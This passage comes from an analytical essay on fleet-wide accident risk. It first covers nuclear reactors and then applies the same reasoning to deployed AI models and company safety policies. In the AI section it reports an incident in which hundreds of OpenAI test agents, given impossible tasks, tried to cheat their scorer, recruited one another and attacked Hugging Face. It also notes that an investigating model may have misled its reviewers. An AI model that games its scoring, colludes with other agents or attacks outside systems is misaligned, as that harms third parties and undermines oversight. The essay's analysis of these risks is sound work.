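No pipe broke and no core was at immediate risk. But French nuclear output fell to about 280 billion kilowatt-hours in 2022, partly because of maintenance delays unrelated to corrosion. In 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association, nuclear plants generated 375.7 billion kilowatt-hours, or 68 percent of the country's electricity. In a country that depends so heavily on one kind of reactor, shutting down a series as a precaution may cause a power shortage, and a regulator under that pressure could be tempted to leave a doubtful series running.

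A shared flaw raises the CDF of many reactors together and keeps it high until somebody notices, though it rarely causes accidents on the same day. Suppose all 57 French reactors have a CDF of 1 in 100,000, and an undetected flaw raises it to 1 in 10,000 at 20 of them for five years. The expected number of accidents in those five years would be about 0.003 without the flaw and about 0.012 with it. That is four times as many, but the published estimates would still show the lower figure.

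A more varied fleet would not be safer on average if every design is equally likely to contain a flaw. Ten designs give ten times as many chances of a flaw, but each flaw affects a tenth of the reactors, so the expected number of accidents is the same. Variety does change the spread of outcomes. A country with one design will probably have no flaw but may have a disastrous one, while a country with ten will more often have a small problem and will almost never have to shut down all its reactors at once.

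This calculation leaves out an advantage of standard designs. An inspector who finds a crack at one reactor knows where to look at all the others, while the owner of a unique reactor has to find each flaw alone. Inspectors found the French cracks during a scheduled inspection, and within months they found more at a string of other plants. EDF could also develop one method of repair for a whole series.

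### A fleet of small reactors

The United States has more than one reason to re-examine its fleet total. PBS NewsHour's *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (2026) describes a revival in many countries. In May 2025, a presidential order led the NRC to propose a broad revision of its rules. The order also called for American nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

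Many proposed reactors are small. The 94 American reactors average about 1,030 megawatts, and the 25 that the World Nuclear Association lists as proposed average about 300. Sweden's six operating reactors average about 1,170 megawatts, compared with 120 for the 16 proposed. These plans would add a modest amount of capacity but a large number of reactors, and accident goals are set per reactor.

Today's reactors, with an average severe core damage risk of 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year, use a little under half of Bernthal's limit of one such accident per 100 years. If they all kept running, the rest would be available for 300 new gigawatts.

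| Size of new reactor | Number needed for 300 gigawatts | CDF each could have |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts | 300 | 18 in a million |
| 300 megawatts | 1,000 | 5.3 in a million |
| 75 megawatts | 4,000 | 1.3 in a million |

The largest new reactors would fit the limit with a core damage frequency (CDF) close to the common benchmark of 1 in 100,000 per year. The smallest would need a CDF of about one-eighth of the benchmark. If they only just met the benchmark, the new reactors alone would have a core damage accident about every 25 years on average.

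Designers say they can do it. Siu and colleagues report CDF estimates for new reactor designs between 4 in 100 million and 2 in a million a year. At the lower end, 4,000 reactors would have an accident once in about 6,000 years. At the upper end, they would have one every 125 years and, together with the existing reactors, would exceed Bernthal's limit. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the calculated frequency of the worst accidents, those with large releases, has fallen even more, by a factor of 1,600 from the first generation of designs to the newest.

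These figures are calculated from designs, and the agency warns that they are not accident statistics. A CDF of 4 in 100 million means one accident in 25 million reactor-years. At that level, the chance that the analysts have missed something probably matters more than anything they have included. A missed flaw would also be in every copy of the design. If a fault in a factory-made module raised the CDF to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and 1,000 of the modules ran for five years, the chance of at least one accident would be about 39 percent. It would be a tenth of a percent or less if the modules were as safe as the best designs are supposed to be.

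Counting reactors may be the wrong test for a fleet, as it can be for a single site, because small cores make each accident smaller. The 4,000 reactors of 75 megawatts contain about as much radioactive material as 300 of 1,000 megawatts. If every reactor had the same CDF, a limit on releases across the fleet would be equally strict for both fleets, and would even favour the small reactors if their containments caught the same share of a smaller amount.

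Public confidence may not fall in proportion to the size of a release. Siu and colleagues list the iodine-131 released in the three best-known accidents: 0.55 terabecquerels at Three Mile Island, about 130,000 at Fukushima Daiichi and 1.2 million at Chernobyl. Three Mile Island released about a two-millionth of what Chernobyl did, yet it led to the American safety goals and helped to stall reactor building for decades. An accident at a 75-megawatt module might do no more harm than Three Mile Island and still have a similar effect on the other 3,999 modules in the fleet.

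The NRC's recent rules don't address the combined risk of a fleet. Under the Part 53 framework, each applicant provides risk metrics only for its own plant. Four thousand modules could be proposed in several hundred applications, all of them acceptable, and the rules wouldn't require anyone to add up their risks.

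## Does the accident record agree with the per-reactor estimates?

Worldwide, reactors have suffered core damage several times as often as current risk assessments would suggest. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors, which average about 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. They also list frequencies that other analysts calculated from past accidents, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000, two to forty times as high. After Fukushima, critics used this gap to argue that risk assessments were unrealistic. In response, George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, started the project that produced the guide.

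The size of the gap depends on what people count as an accident and on which reactors they compare.

### What counts as an accident

To get a frequency from past accidents, analysts divide the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years. They broadly agree on the reactor-years, about 15,000 by 2012, but disagree on the number of accidents, partly because nobody publishes an authoritative list. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, found that even the IAEA keeps no comprehensive record of core damage. He counted eight cases of significant melting at commercial reactors: two at Saint-Laurent in France, three at Fukushima Daiichi, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, leave out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald, include a 1967 accident at a Scottish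 power reactor, and count Fukushima once, for a total of four. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, count five reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

The table combines these three counts with those that Siu and colleagues list.

| What the analysts counted | Fukushima counts as | Total | Reactor-years | Frequency per 10,000 reactor-years |
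|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage at boiling water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 3 | 1,900 | 16 |
| Core damage at any reactor ever connected to a grid | 3 | 11 | 14,400 | 8 |
| Significant melting at commercial reactors | 3 | 8 | 15,247 | 5 |
| Core damage, without the doubtful cases | 3 | 6 | 15,400 | 4 |
| The best-known core damage accidents | 3 | 5 | 15,000 | 3 |
| Core melts at power reactors | 1 | 4 | 14,766 | 3 |
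| Accidents rated 7 on the international scale, the highest level | 3 | 4 | 14,500 | 3, which the analysts lowered to 2 |
| Accidents rated 5 or higher | 1 | 3 | about 15,000 | 2 |

The counts of 11 and six both come from lists that the analyst Thomas Cochran published a year apart. Siu and colleagues got six by leaving out the cases that Cochran marked as questionable in the later list. The highest frequency is the least useful, since choosing a type of reactor because it has just had an accident will nearly always make the frequency for that type look high.

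The definition of an accident matters even more for less severe accidents. Ha-Duong and Journé's *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) puts the chance of at least one accident in a random five-year period at 14 percent for level 7 and 67 percent for level 4 or above.

Counts of large releases differ too. Siu and colleagues count only Chernobyl, which gives 7 in 100,000 per reactor-year. They exclude Fukushima because people began to evacuate about 6 hours into the accident, before the first reactor released its material at about 15 hours. Raju counts five large releases, including Three Mile Island, where very little escaped, and gets 3.3 in 10,000. Both figures are far above the average of about 4 in a million in recent American assessments.

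### One accident or three at Fukushima?

Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima as one accident because one earthquake and its tsunami caused all the damage. Raju counts it as three because each of the three reactors contributes its own years of operation to the total, and calls a count of one incorrect.

Checking a per-reactor goal against the accident record requires a count of damaged cores. Suppose 100 reactors stand in pairs, and the two reactors in a pair always fail together. If one pair has an accident in 100 years, two cores are damaged in 10,000 reactor-years, so each reactor's CDF is about 2 in 10,000 per year. Counting one accident would give 1 in 10,000, and each reactor would look twice as safe as it is only because it has a neighbour. A government that wants to know how often it will face a new disaster should count one accident.

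The choice changes Raju's frequency from 1 in 1,906 reactor-years to 1 in 2,541. This difference is smaller than the one between the lists, and much too small to explain a tenfold gap.

Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three matters more for the margin of error than for the average. The usual formulas assume that accidents are independent, but the three at Fukushima were not, so entering them separately makes the range too narrow. Siu and colleagues calculate a 90 percent range of 2 to 7 in 10,000 for the world's reactors, but they treat the six damaged cores on their list as six independent events. A better method would count damaged cores for the average and independent accidents for the uncertainty.

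### How much a few accidents can show

Rose and Sweeting estimate one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, based on four melts in 14,766 reactor-years. Their 95 percent interval runs from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. The higher rate corresponds to an average of 10.24 melts over the period, which would give only a 2.5 percent chance of four or fewer. The lower rate corresponds to an average of 1.09 melts, which would give only a 2.5 percent chance of four or more.

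For a world with 443 reactors, the average number of core melts over the next 25 years is estimated at about three, with a range from 0.82 to 7.7. The actual number could fall outside this range, which is only for the average. For example, if the average were 0.82, there would be a 44 percent chance of no melts.

The American assessments' average of 5 in 100,000, or one in 20,000, lies outside this interval. But three of the four melts happened in other countries, at reactors those assessments did not cover. Siu and colleagues also did the calculation for the United States alone, which has had one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. They estimated about 3 in 10,000, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. The assessments' average is well within that range, so the American accident record does not contradict the assessments. But the top of the range is 80 times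 the bottom, so almost any plausible estimate would fit.

Many of these counts also date from 2011 and 2012, just after an accident, when the frequency looks its highest. No power reactor is known to have suffered core damage since. About 400 reactors running for the 13 years to the end of 2025 add some 5,200 reactor-years, which lowers Raju's frequency from about 5 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000. If Rose and Sweeting's one in 3,700 were right, the chance of no core melt in those years would have been 25 percent. At 5 in 100,000, it would have been 77 percent. The absence of melts is therefore about three times as likely at the lower frequency, which is weak evidence for it.

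### Measuring accidents by their cost

Severe accidents are so few that some analysts also use smaller ones. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, assembled 216 accidents and incidents from 1952 to 2014, at fuel factories and waste sites as well as reactors, and compared their costs in dollars. According to an earlier draft, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), the cost includes destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and insurance claims, plus 6 million dollars for each death. Reports of small accidents are patchy, so the main analysis uses only the 104 events that cost at least 20 million dollars, counting Fukushima as one event.

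The model has two parts. The frequency of these costly events has fallen since the 1970s, to about 0.003 per reactor per year. With 388 reactors running, that is slightly more than one a year. The second part is the spread of costs. In the draft, the chance that a costly event reaches at least x million dollars is

P(cost ≥ x) = (x / 20)^(−0.55)

About 1 in 13 such events would therefore cost 2 billion dollars or more, and about 1 in 140 would cost at least 166 billion, the estimate for Fukushima. At 1.16 events a year, an event as costly as Fukushima would happen about 0.008 times a year, which gives a 50 percent chance of at least one in about 85 years. The published paper gives 60 to 150 years, depending on the assumptions, and 10 to 20 years for an event as costly as Three Mile Island. These ranges correspond to 1 to 3 events as costly as Fukushima per 100,000 reactor-years, and 1 to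 2 as costly as Three Mile Island per 10,000 reactor-years.

These estimates differ from core damage frequencies because they include expensive accidents that involved no reactor, such as those at reprocessing plants. The figure for the worst accidents depends on extrapolating a curve to the most expensive events, and Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 percent of all costs in the data. The 2015 draft, which used 174 events, gave 50 years for the next accident on the scale of Fukushima, instead of 60 to 150 years.

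The data also have gaps. Rose and Sweeting found that an earlier list by Sovacool included 54 accidents in the United States, compared with about 15 if the rate had matched that of other countries. They could not tell whether American reactors have more accidents or American reporters and regulators publish more of them.

After Three Mile Island, moderately expensive accidents became less common, but extreme ones did not. A drop in small incidents is therefore poor evidence that disasters have become rarer in the same proportion.

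### Are reactors similar enough to count together?

The NRC's main objection to all such counts is that reactors are not interchangeable. Siu and colleagues write that past accidents can be used to predict the behaviour of a group of plants only if the plants have the same design and run under the same conditions. CDF estimates for American boiling water reactors alone range from about 4 in a million to 80 in a million, a factor of 20. Plants have also changed in response to accidents and to the assessments themselves. When a member of the public argued that the CDF for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio should be based on the worldwide record, the NRC staff replied that this would ignore differences in design, procedures and regulation, and the lessons of past accidents.

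In their 2018 paper, Wheatley and colleagues accept that a regulator needs figures for each plant, but argue that the differences between plants are easy to exaggerate. Most reactors belong to the same generation, come from a small number of vendors and face similar dangers, such as losing their grid power. Every major accident also had precursors at other plants. They point out in the 2015 draft that insurers' clients also differ and learn from their losses, yet insurers still find stable patterns in the claims.

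The NRC's objection is right for any particular reactor but doesn't apply to the past average. Suppose half of a fleet has a CDF of 1 in 100,000 a year and the other half 1 in 1,000. In 10,000 reactor-years, the fleet would have about five accidents, so a simple count would give 5 in 10,000 a year. No reactor has that frequency, and it overstates the risk of each safer reactor by a factor of fifty. But it is the correct average for the fleet, and it can be used to predict the number of accidents if the fleet stays the same.

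Changes over time are a bigger problem for the critics, because a fleet that has improved will have fewer accidents than its past average suggests. Siu and colleagues concede that worldwide counts still have some use, because if the counts differ greatly from the assessments, analysts have a reason to re-examine how they build their models.

### Evidence from near misses

Analysts can follow these changes by studying precursors, events that would have led to core damage if something else had also gone wrong. The 2011 event at Fukushima Daini, which kept one of its four external power lines, is an example. Analysts estimate the chance that each precursor would have led to core damage, add up these chances and divide by the number of reactor-years. If ten precursors happened in 1,000 reactor-years, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, the estimated CDF would be 10 × 0.001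 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

In their 2018 paper, Wheatley and colleagues did this for four regions. The table gives frequencies per 10,000 reactor-years.

| Region | Reactor-years | From precursors | Added by the worst events |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, whole history | 4,300 | 2.5 | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States since 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | None |
| Northern and western Europe, and Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | None |
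| Japan, South Korea and India | 2,800 | 1.4 | 12.1 (Fukushima Daiichi and Daini) |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 4.8 | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

The American figure since 1980, 6 in 100,000, is very close to the average of 5 in 100,000 from recent assessments. This is the best evidence that the American estimates are about right for today's plants. But the analysts calculated the chance that a precursor would have led to core damage with the same kind of model they want to check, so the two figures are only partly independent. According to the same paper, the NRC's models did not include 30 percent of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Outside the United States, the analysts had to infer the chances from each event's rating on the international scale, which makes those figures very imprecise.

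Precursors also allow a check on the NRC's 1975 study, which estimated a core melt frequency of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The agency's later analysis of precursors put the core damage frequency for 1969 to 1979 at 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year, about 46 times as high. Part of the difference arises because the study estimated core melting instead of core damage and did not quantify the risk from earthquakes, fires or floods. Even so, the difference shows that an assessment can greatly underestimate risk when it leaves things out.

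### Causes that the models miss

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared the accident record with typical estimates from safety assessments. Even the high end of those estimates, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, implies about one core damage event by 2011, but there were three to five. The expected number of large releases was about 0.1, but there were two to four. They call the discrepancies worrying but warn that such small numbers can't support broad conclusions.

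Their explanation is that assessments study one reactor at a time, treat the plant as largely closed off from its surroundings, and handle chains of failures poorly. Some specialists in risk assessment reply that the method is sound, and that people compare the record with assessments that covered only internal faults or normal operation. This is a good defence of the method, but the figures from those assessments are still too low.

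Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, go further and argue that calculated CDFs can be too low but never too high, and that nobody can correct the error. They argue that analysts estimate the share of initiating events that lead to core damage from the chance that the protective systems are out of order at an arbitrary moment. But an initiating event may itself disable those systems, as the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi did to 12 of the 13 emergency generators.

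An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a disturbance happens once in 100 years and the protection is out of order 0.01% of the time. Multiplying these gives a CDF of 1 in a million per year. If the disturbance also disables working protection 1 time in 1,000, the true CDF is about 11 in a million per year.

The warning is useful, but the argument has two weaknesses. In the mathematical model, an event damages the core only if the protection had already failed when the event arrived, so the proof doesn't cover cases like the tsunami. Modern assessments also include many links of this kind, as the NRC's study of its reference plant did for earthquakes. The error is limited to the links that analysts leave out or underestimate, and cautious assumptions elsewhere in the assessment may offset it.

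Wortman and colleagues also doubt that a single long-run CDF exists when the climate is changing and engineers keep finding and fixing faults. They conclude that regulators should replace CDF with well-developed prescriptive rules. But such rules don't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide how large a flood or earthquake the plant must withstand.

### Which frequencies can the record rule out?

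The next table shows how likely the accident record would be if every reactor had the same CDF and accidents were independent. It uses Raju's 15,247 reactor-years and counts Fukushima as one accident. The three-accident count covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the six-accident count is Raju's full list. The calculation slightly favours the assessments because it counts each expected damaged core as a separate accident.

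| CDF per reactor-year | Average number of accidents | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 5 in 100,000 | 0.76 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 83% | 31% |

The world's reactors have clearly not had an average CDF of 1 in 100,000 over their history, and an average of 5 in 100,000 is unlikely. An average of 1 in 10,000, the American guideline, is quite possible if only the three famous accidents count, but very unlikely if all six do.

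Raju used a similar calculation to test vendors' much lower figures for new designs: about 7 in 10 million for the French EPR, 5 in 10 million for the American AP1000 and 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam in India. Even on assumptions that favoured the industry, the chance that past reactors had a CDF of 1 in 10 million or less was about 4 in a trillion trillion. Raju found that the conclusion held even if safety had improved exponentially or varied between regions. None of the accidents happened at these new designs, so the calculation can't establish their CDF, but it does indicate that vendors are claiming they are hundreds or thousands of times safer than earlier reactors.

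Operating experience can't confirm such claims either. If a group of reactors has run without core damage, its average CDF is below about 3 divided by its reactor-years of operation, with 95 percent confidence. The United States has had no core damage in the 3,440 reactor-years that Wheatley and colleagues counted from 1980, which shows only that the average CDF was below about 9 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Confirming 5 in 100,000 would take 60,000 reactor-years, or about 640 years with today's 94 reactors. Confirming the AP1000's claimed figure would take about 6 million reactor-years.

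## What carries over to many deployed AI systems?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run in far more copies than there are reactors, and several companies operate them. The arithmetic of fleet risk applies to them too, though failures among copies of one model are much less independent than failures among reactors.

### What plays the part of the reactor?

A developer trains a model once, producing a large file of numbers called the model's weights. Many computers can then load the same weights. Each running copy is called an instance, and an instance that can use tools and work through a task in many steps is called an agent.

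| Nuclear power | AI | What the members have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | One instance or agent | The weights, which are identical in every copy |
| Site | One developer's whole deployment of one model | Weights, safeguards, servers and staff |
| Fleet | All models of all developers | Similar training data and methods, and the same attackers |

The first row is the weakest match. A reactor stands in one place for decades and has its own pumps and often its own licence, whereas an agent may exist for a few minutes, and the developer starts another for the next task. A deployment is in some ways a better counterpart to the reactor, because a developer tests, releases and withdraws it as a whole.

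Distance also matters less for AI than for reactors, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease that starts with one company's model can reach people anywhere. Everyone is in effect a neighbour of every deployment. The fairness argument behind the NRC's 1983 decision is weakest for the risk to a neighbour, so it has little force for AI.

### Adding up over deployments

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a given deployment causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that ten developers run three deployments each, and that catastrophes at different deployments are independent.

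| | Average interval | Chance in 1 year | Chance in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deployment | 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1% |
| One developer with 3 deployments | 333 years | 0.3% | 3% |
| All 30 deployments | 33 years | 3% | 26% |

Even if every developer truthfully reported that each of its models met the limit, the public would still face a one in four chance of a catastrophe within ten years.

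The table treats a deployment as one thing that either fails or doesn't. Failures of the copies within it are more closely linked than failures of any two reactors. Two instances of a model have exactly the same weights, while even identical reactors have separate pumps that wear at different rates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of errors in AI forecasts, summarizes earlier theory as claiming that when many institutions use one model, their errors are perfectly correlated.

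That is right for a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, but slightly overstated for language models, which usually pick their words partly at random and get different tasks from different users. The copies share every weakness, but they don't all encounter the situation that exposes it. In the NRC's formula for double accidents, the coupling factor would be close to 1, but the share of disturbances that reach both copies could be small.

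Another invented example shows how a shared flaw changes the risk. A model's copies carry out 10 million tasks a year, and on average one task in a million ends in a serious failure. If the failures are independent, there will be about 10 a year, and nearly always between 4 and 17. If instead there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the copies share a flaw that causes a serious failure in one task in 1,000, and they otherwise never fail, the average is still 10 failures a year. But there is then a 99.9% chance of no failures in the year and a 0.1% chance of about 10,000.

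Testing works better against the second kind of risk. If the developer runs 10,000 test tasks before release, it has only a 1 percent chance of seeing any of the independent failures, but a flawed model would fail about 10 of those tests, and the developer would almost certainly notice. This holds only if the tests reproduce the conditions that trigger the flaw. A flaw that appears only in situations nobody thought to test would go undetected and end up in every copy.

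### Do models from different companies fail alike?

If each company's model had its own weaknesses, a fleet of many models would rarely fail all at once. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same answer.

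| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models agreed more often if they came from the same company or shared the same basic architecture. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 percentage points more often than two average models, while coming from the same company added only about 2 points. So the most accurate models, which are the ones most people want to use, also make the most similar mistakes, even when rival companies built them.

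A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Someone counting developers would wrongly count these models as two independent systems.

These percentages are not coupling factors, though, because Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only questions that both models got wrong. The comparison with random guessing also overstates the dependence somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated test-takers would tend to pick them. Exam mistakes are also very different from accidents. The study is good evidence that using different brands of model doesn't guarantee different behaviour, but it can't supply a number for a risk assessment.

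The same researchers also simulated a job market, where the effect is easier to measure. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent (0.75 to the 20th power) would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75 percent of applicants would get none. When each firm picked one of the available models at random, about 20 percent got none.

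The 20 firms produced the same 20 percent that five or six firms would if they ranked people independently. Some of the overlap is legitimate, since several models may correctly rate an applicant as unsuited to the job. Some firms will also have picked the same model, which adds to the overlap.

Researchers call the use of one algorithm for a whole class of decisions "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of planting a single crop. They disagree on how bad it is. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against a quick analogy with agriculture and concludes that the usual objections either fail or are not decisive. The objections it considers concern people whom every institution rejects, people's ability to understand and game the system, and the information lost when everyone decides the same way. A catastrophe in many places at once is a different worry. The arithmetic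 of reactors supports part of the paper's caution there, because dependence between failures does not change their average number. Dependence still matters a great deal if one very large accident is much worse than the same damage spread out.

Developers could probably make their models more varied without making them worse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. But standard training often doesn't produce this variety unless someone aims for it. Similarly, a reactor owner pays extra to buy two makes of pump, and has little reason to do so if the benefit goes mostly to other people.

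### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, data and the leaderboard mentioned above. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

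The share of agents that joined depends heavily on which agents one counts.

| Group of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched (tens of thousands) | At most 3.5%, if there were at least 20,000 |
| Those that used the message board (about 1,200) | About 58% |
| Those active on the board as the attack grew (533 with transcripts) | Over 90% |

A single figure for how often agents fail together would hide a large difference between situations, as it would for losses of grid power at reactors. Agents without access to the board could not join the attack, while those that found it during the attack nearly always joined.

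Several kinds of dependence combined in this attack. About 95 percent of the agents were instances of one internal research model, so they had the same weights. Many also had the same kind of trigger, an impossible task. According to the people who wrote the test, 30 to 40 percent of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. The agents on the board had usually been given an impossible task, so they looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and the attack grew out of a search for information about how the scorer worked.

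The failure also spread from agent to agent. One agent sent roughly 10 percent of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own task. Recruitment resembles the spread of hydrogen between units at Fukushima Daiichi more than it resembles a shared defect. It could continue through a whole population of agents, since each new recruit can recruit others.

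A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, supplied about 5 percent of the attackers. It accounted for about 10 percent (122 of 1,196) of the transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the board. Its agents may therefore have been less inclined to join the attack, or they may just have arrived at quieter times.

The incident doesn't give a failure rate for models in public use, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The main culprit was also a model that OpenAI used only internally, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe, but this is the company's own judgement about a test it didn't run at the time. If the claim is right,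 one safeguard protects all the copies of a model, though any way around it would also work on all of them.

Wijk and colleagues had six days to investigate the attack and over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. Kim and colleagues measured a form of this problem in their exam data. When one model graded the others, it marked wrong answers as right if it had made the same mistake, and in some cases it was especially generous to models from its own company.

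As with Fukushima, the number of accidents depends on the purpose of the count. Someone estimating how likely an agent is to misbehave should count 700 agents, and a government planning for such attacks should count one attack.

### What the present rules count

AI companies and governments have set thresholds of their own, mostly in words, and mostly for one model at a time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of the company that makes Claude, bases its recommendations on what a model can do. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons. Past that threshold, the policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. The policy gives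 no probability for "significantly" and no period of exposure.

However, it does require something like a site assessment. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers all the models it has released, plus the internal models that add significantly to certain risks. The report has to estimate the risk that remains from each kind of threat after precautions, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. American reactor owners have no duty to assess everything on their sites together. But the reports cover only Anthropic's models, just as a site assessment covers only one site.

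Other rules apply more narrowly, to individual models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", to each model and requires matching safeguards. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they put it on the market.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident involving a developer's frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. Twenty incidents that each killed ten people would not meet the definition. The law mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and it doesn't cap the risk.

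None of these rules accounts for the total risk from all developers. Reactor regulation has the same gap for the national fleet, but the gap does more harm in AI because distance does not protect anyone from other companies' models.

Adding up the companies' own estimates would not always give the total risk, either. Suppose that any one of five models could give a terrorist group the help it needs, and that their availability creates a 2 percent chance of an attack per year. If one company withdrew its model, the group would use another, and the chance would stay at 2 percent. Each company could then correctly report that its own model adds no risk, and the five estimates would add up to zero.

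Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning "marginal risk analysis", and its policy sets conditions on it. If the company thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must describe how its models and precautions compare with its competitors'. If the argument played a major role, the Risk Report needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These conditions make the reasoning visible but do not change the 2 percent.

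### A pause that depends on the competition

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, and to stopping if it could not. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. The company argued that the danger depends on the combined actions of all developers, and that if one paused while others continued without strong precautions, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

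The policy now has two commitments to delay, and what Anthropic promises in them depends on its rivals. Both cover only "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

| Situation of the competitors | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
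| All that have one, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| At least one has such a model and no strong safety argument | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other two, and it is the case Anthropic was worried about when it rewrote the policy. The company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

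A site limit for reactors would mean that a new neighbour can oblige the first reactor to be safer, whereas under Anthropic's policy a dangerous competitor removes an obligation. Both can make sense. Shutting down a reactor removes its risk, and the reactor next door doesn't run any harder as a result. A company that stops developing AI may lose its customers to a competitor, so part of the risk moves elsewhere.

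The weakness is that if five companies each make their restraint depend on the restraint of the others, all five may carry on while each sincerely believes that the risk is too high. It also matters who judges the lead. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports a second reason for the change. Crossing a threshold under the old policy would have required very expensive precautions or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise them if other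 developers did not adopt similar ones.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, since one of the commitments the company gave up was not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Karnofsky's point about the small print is fair, but a commitment that ends when competitors don't share it was least likely to hold when people would have relied on it.

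Companies have since slowed down for other reasons. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, paused the general release of new advanced models, and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the postponement proactive and said it was not a response to a particular danger. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. So a developer may hold back without being required to, but outsiders can't count on that when they estimate the total risk.

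### Could developers share a risk budget?

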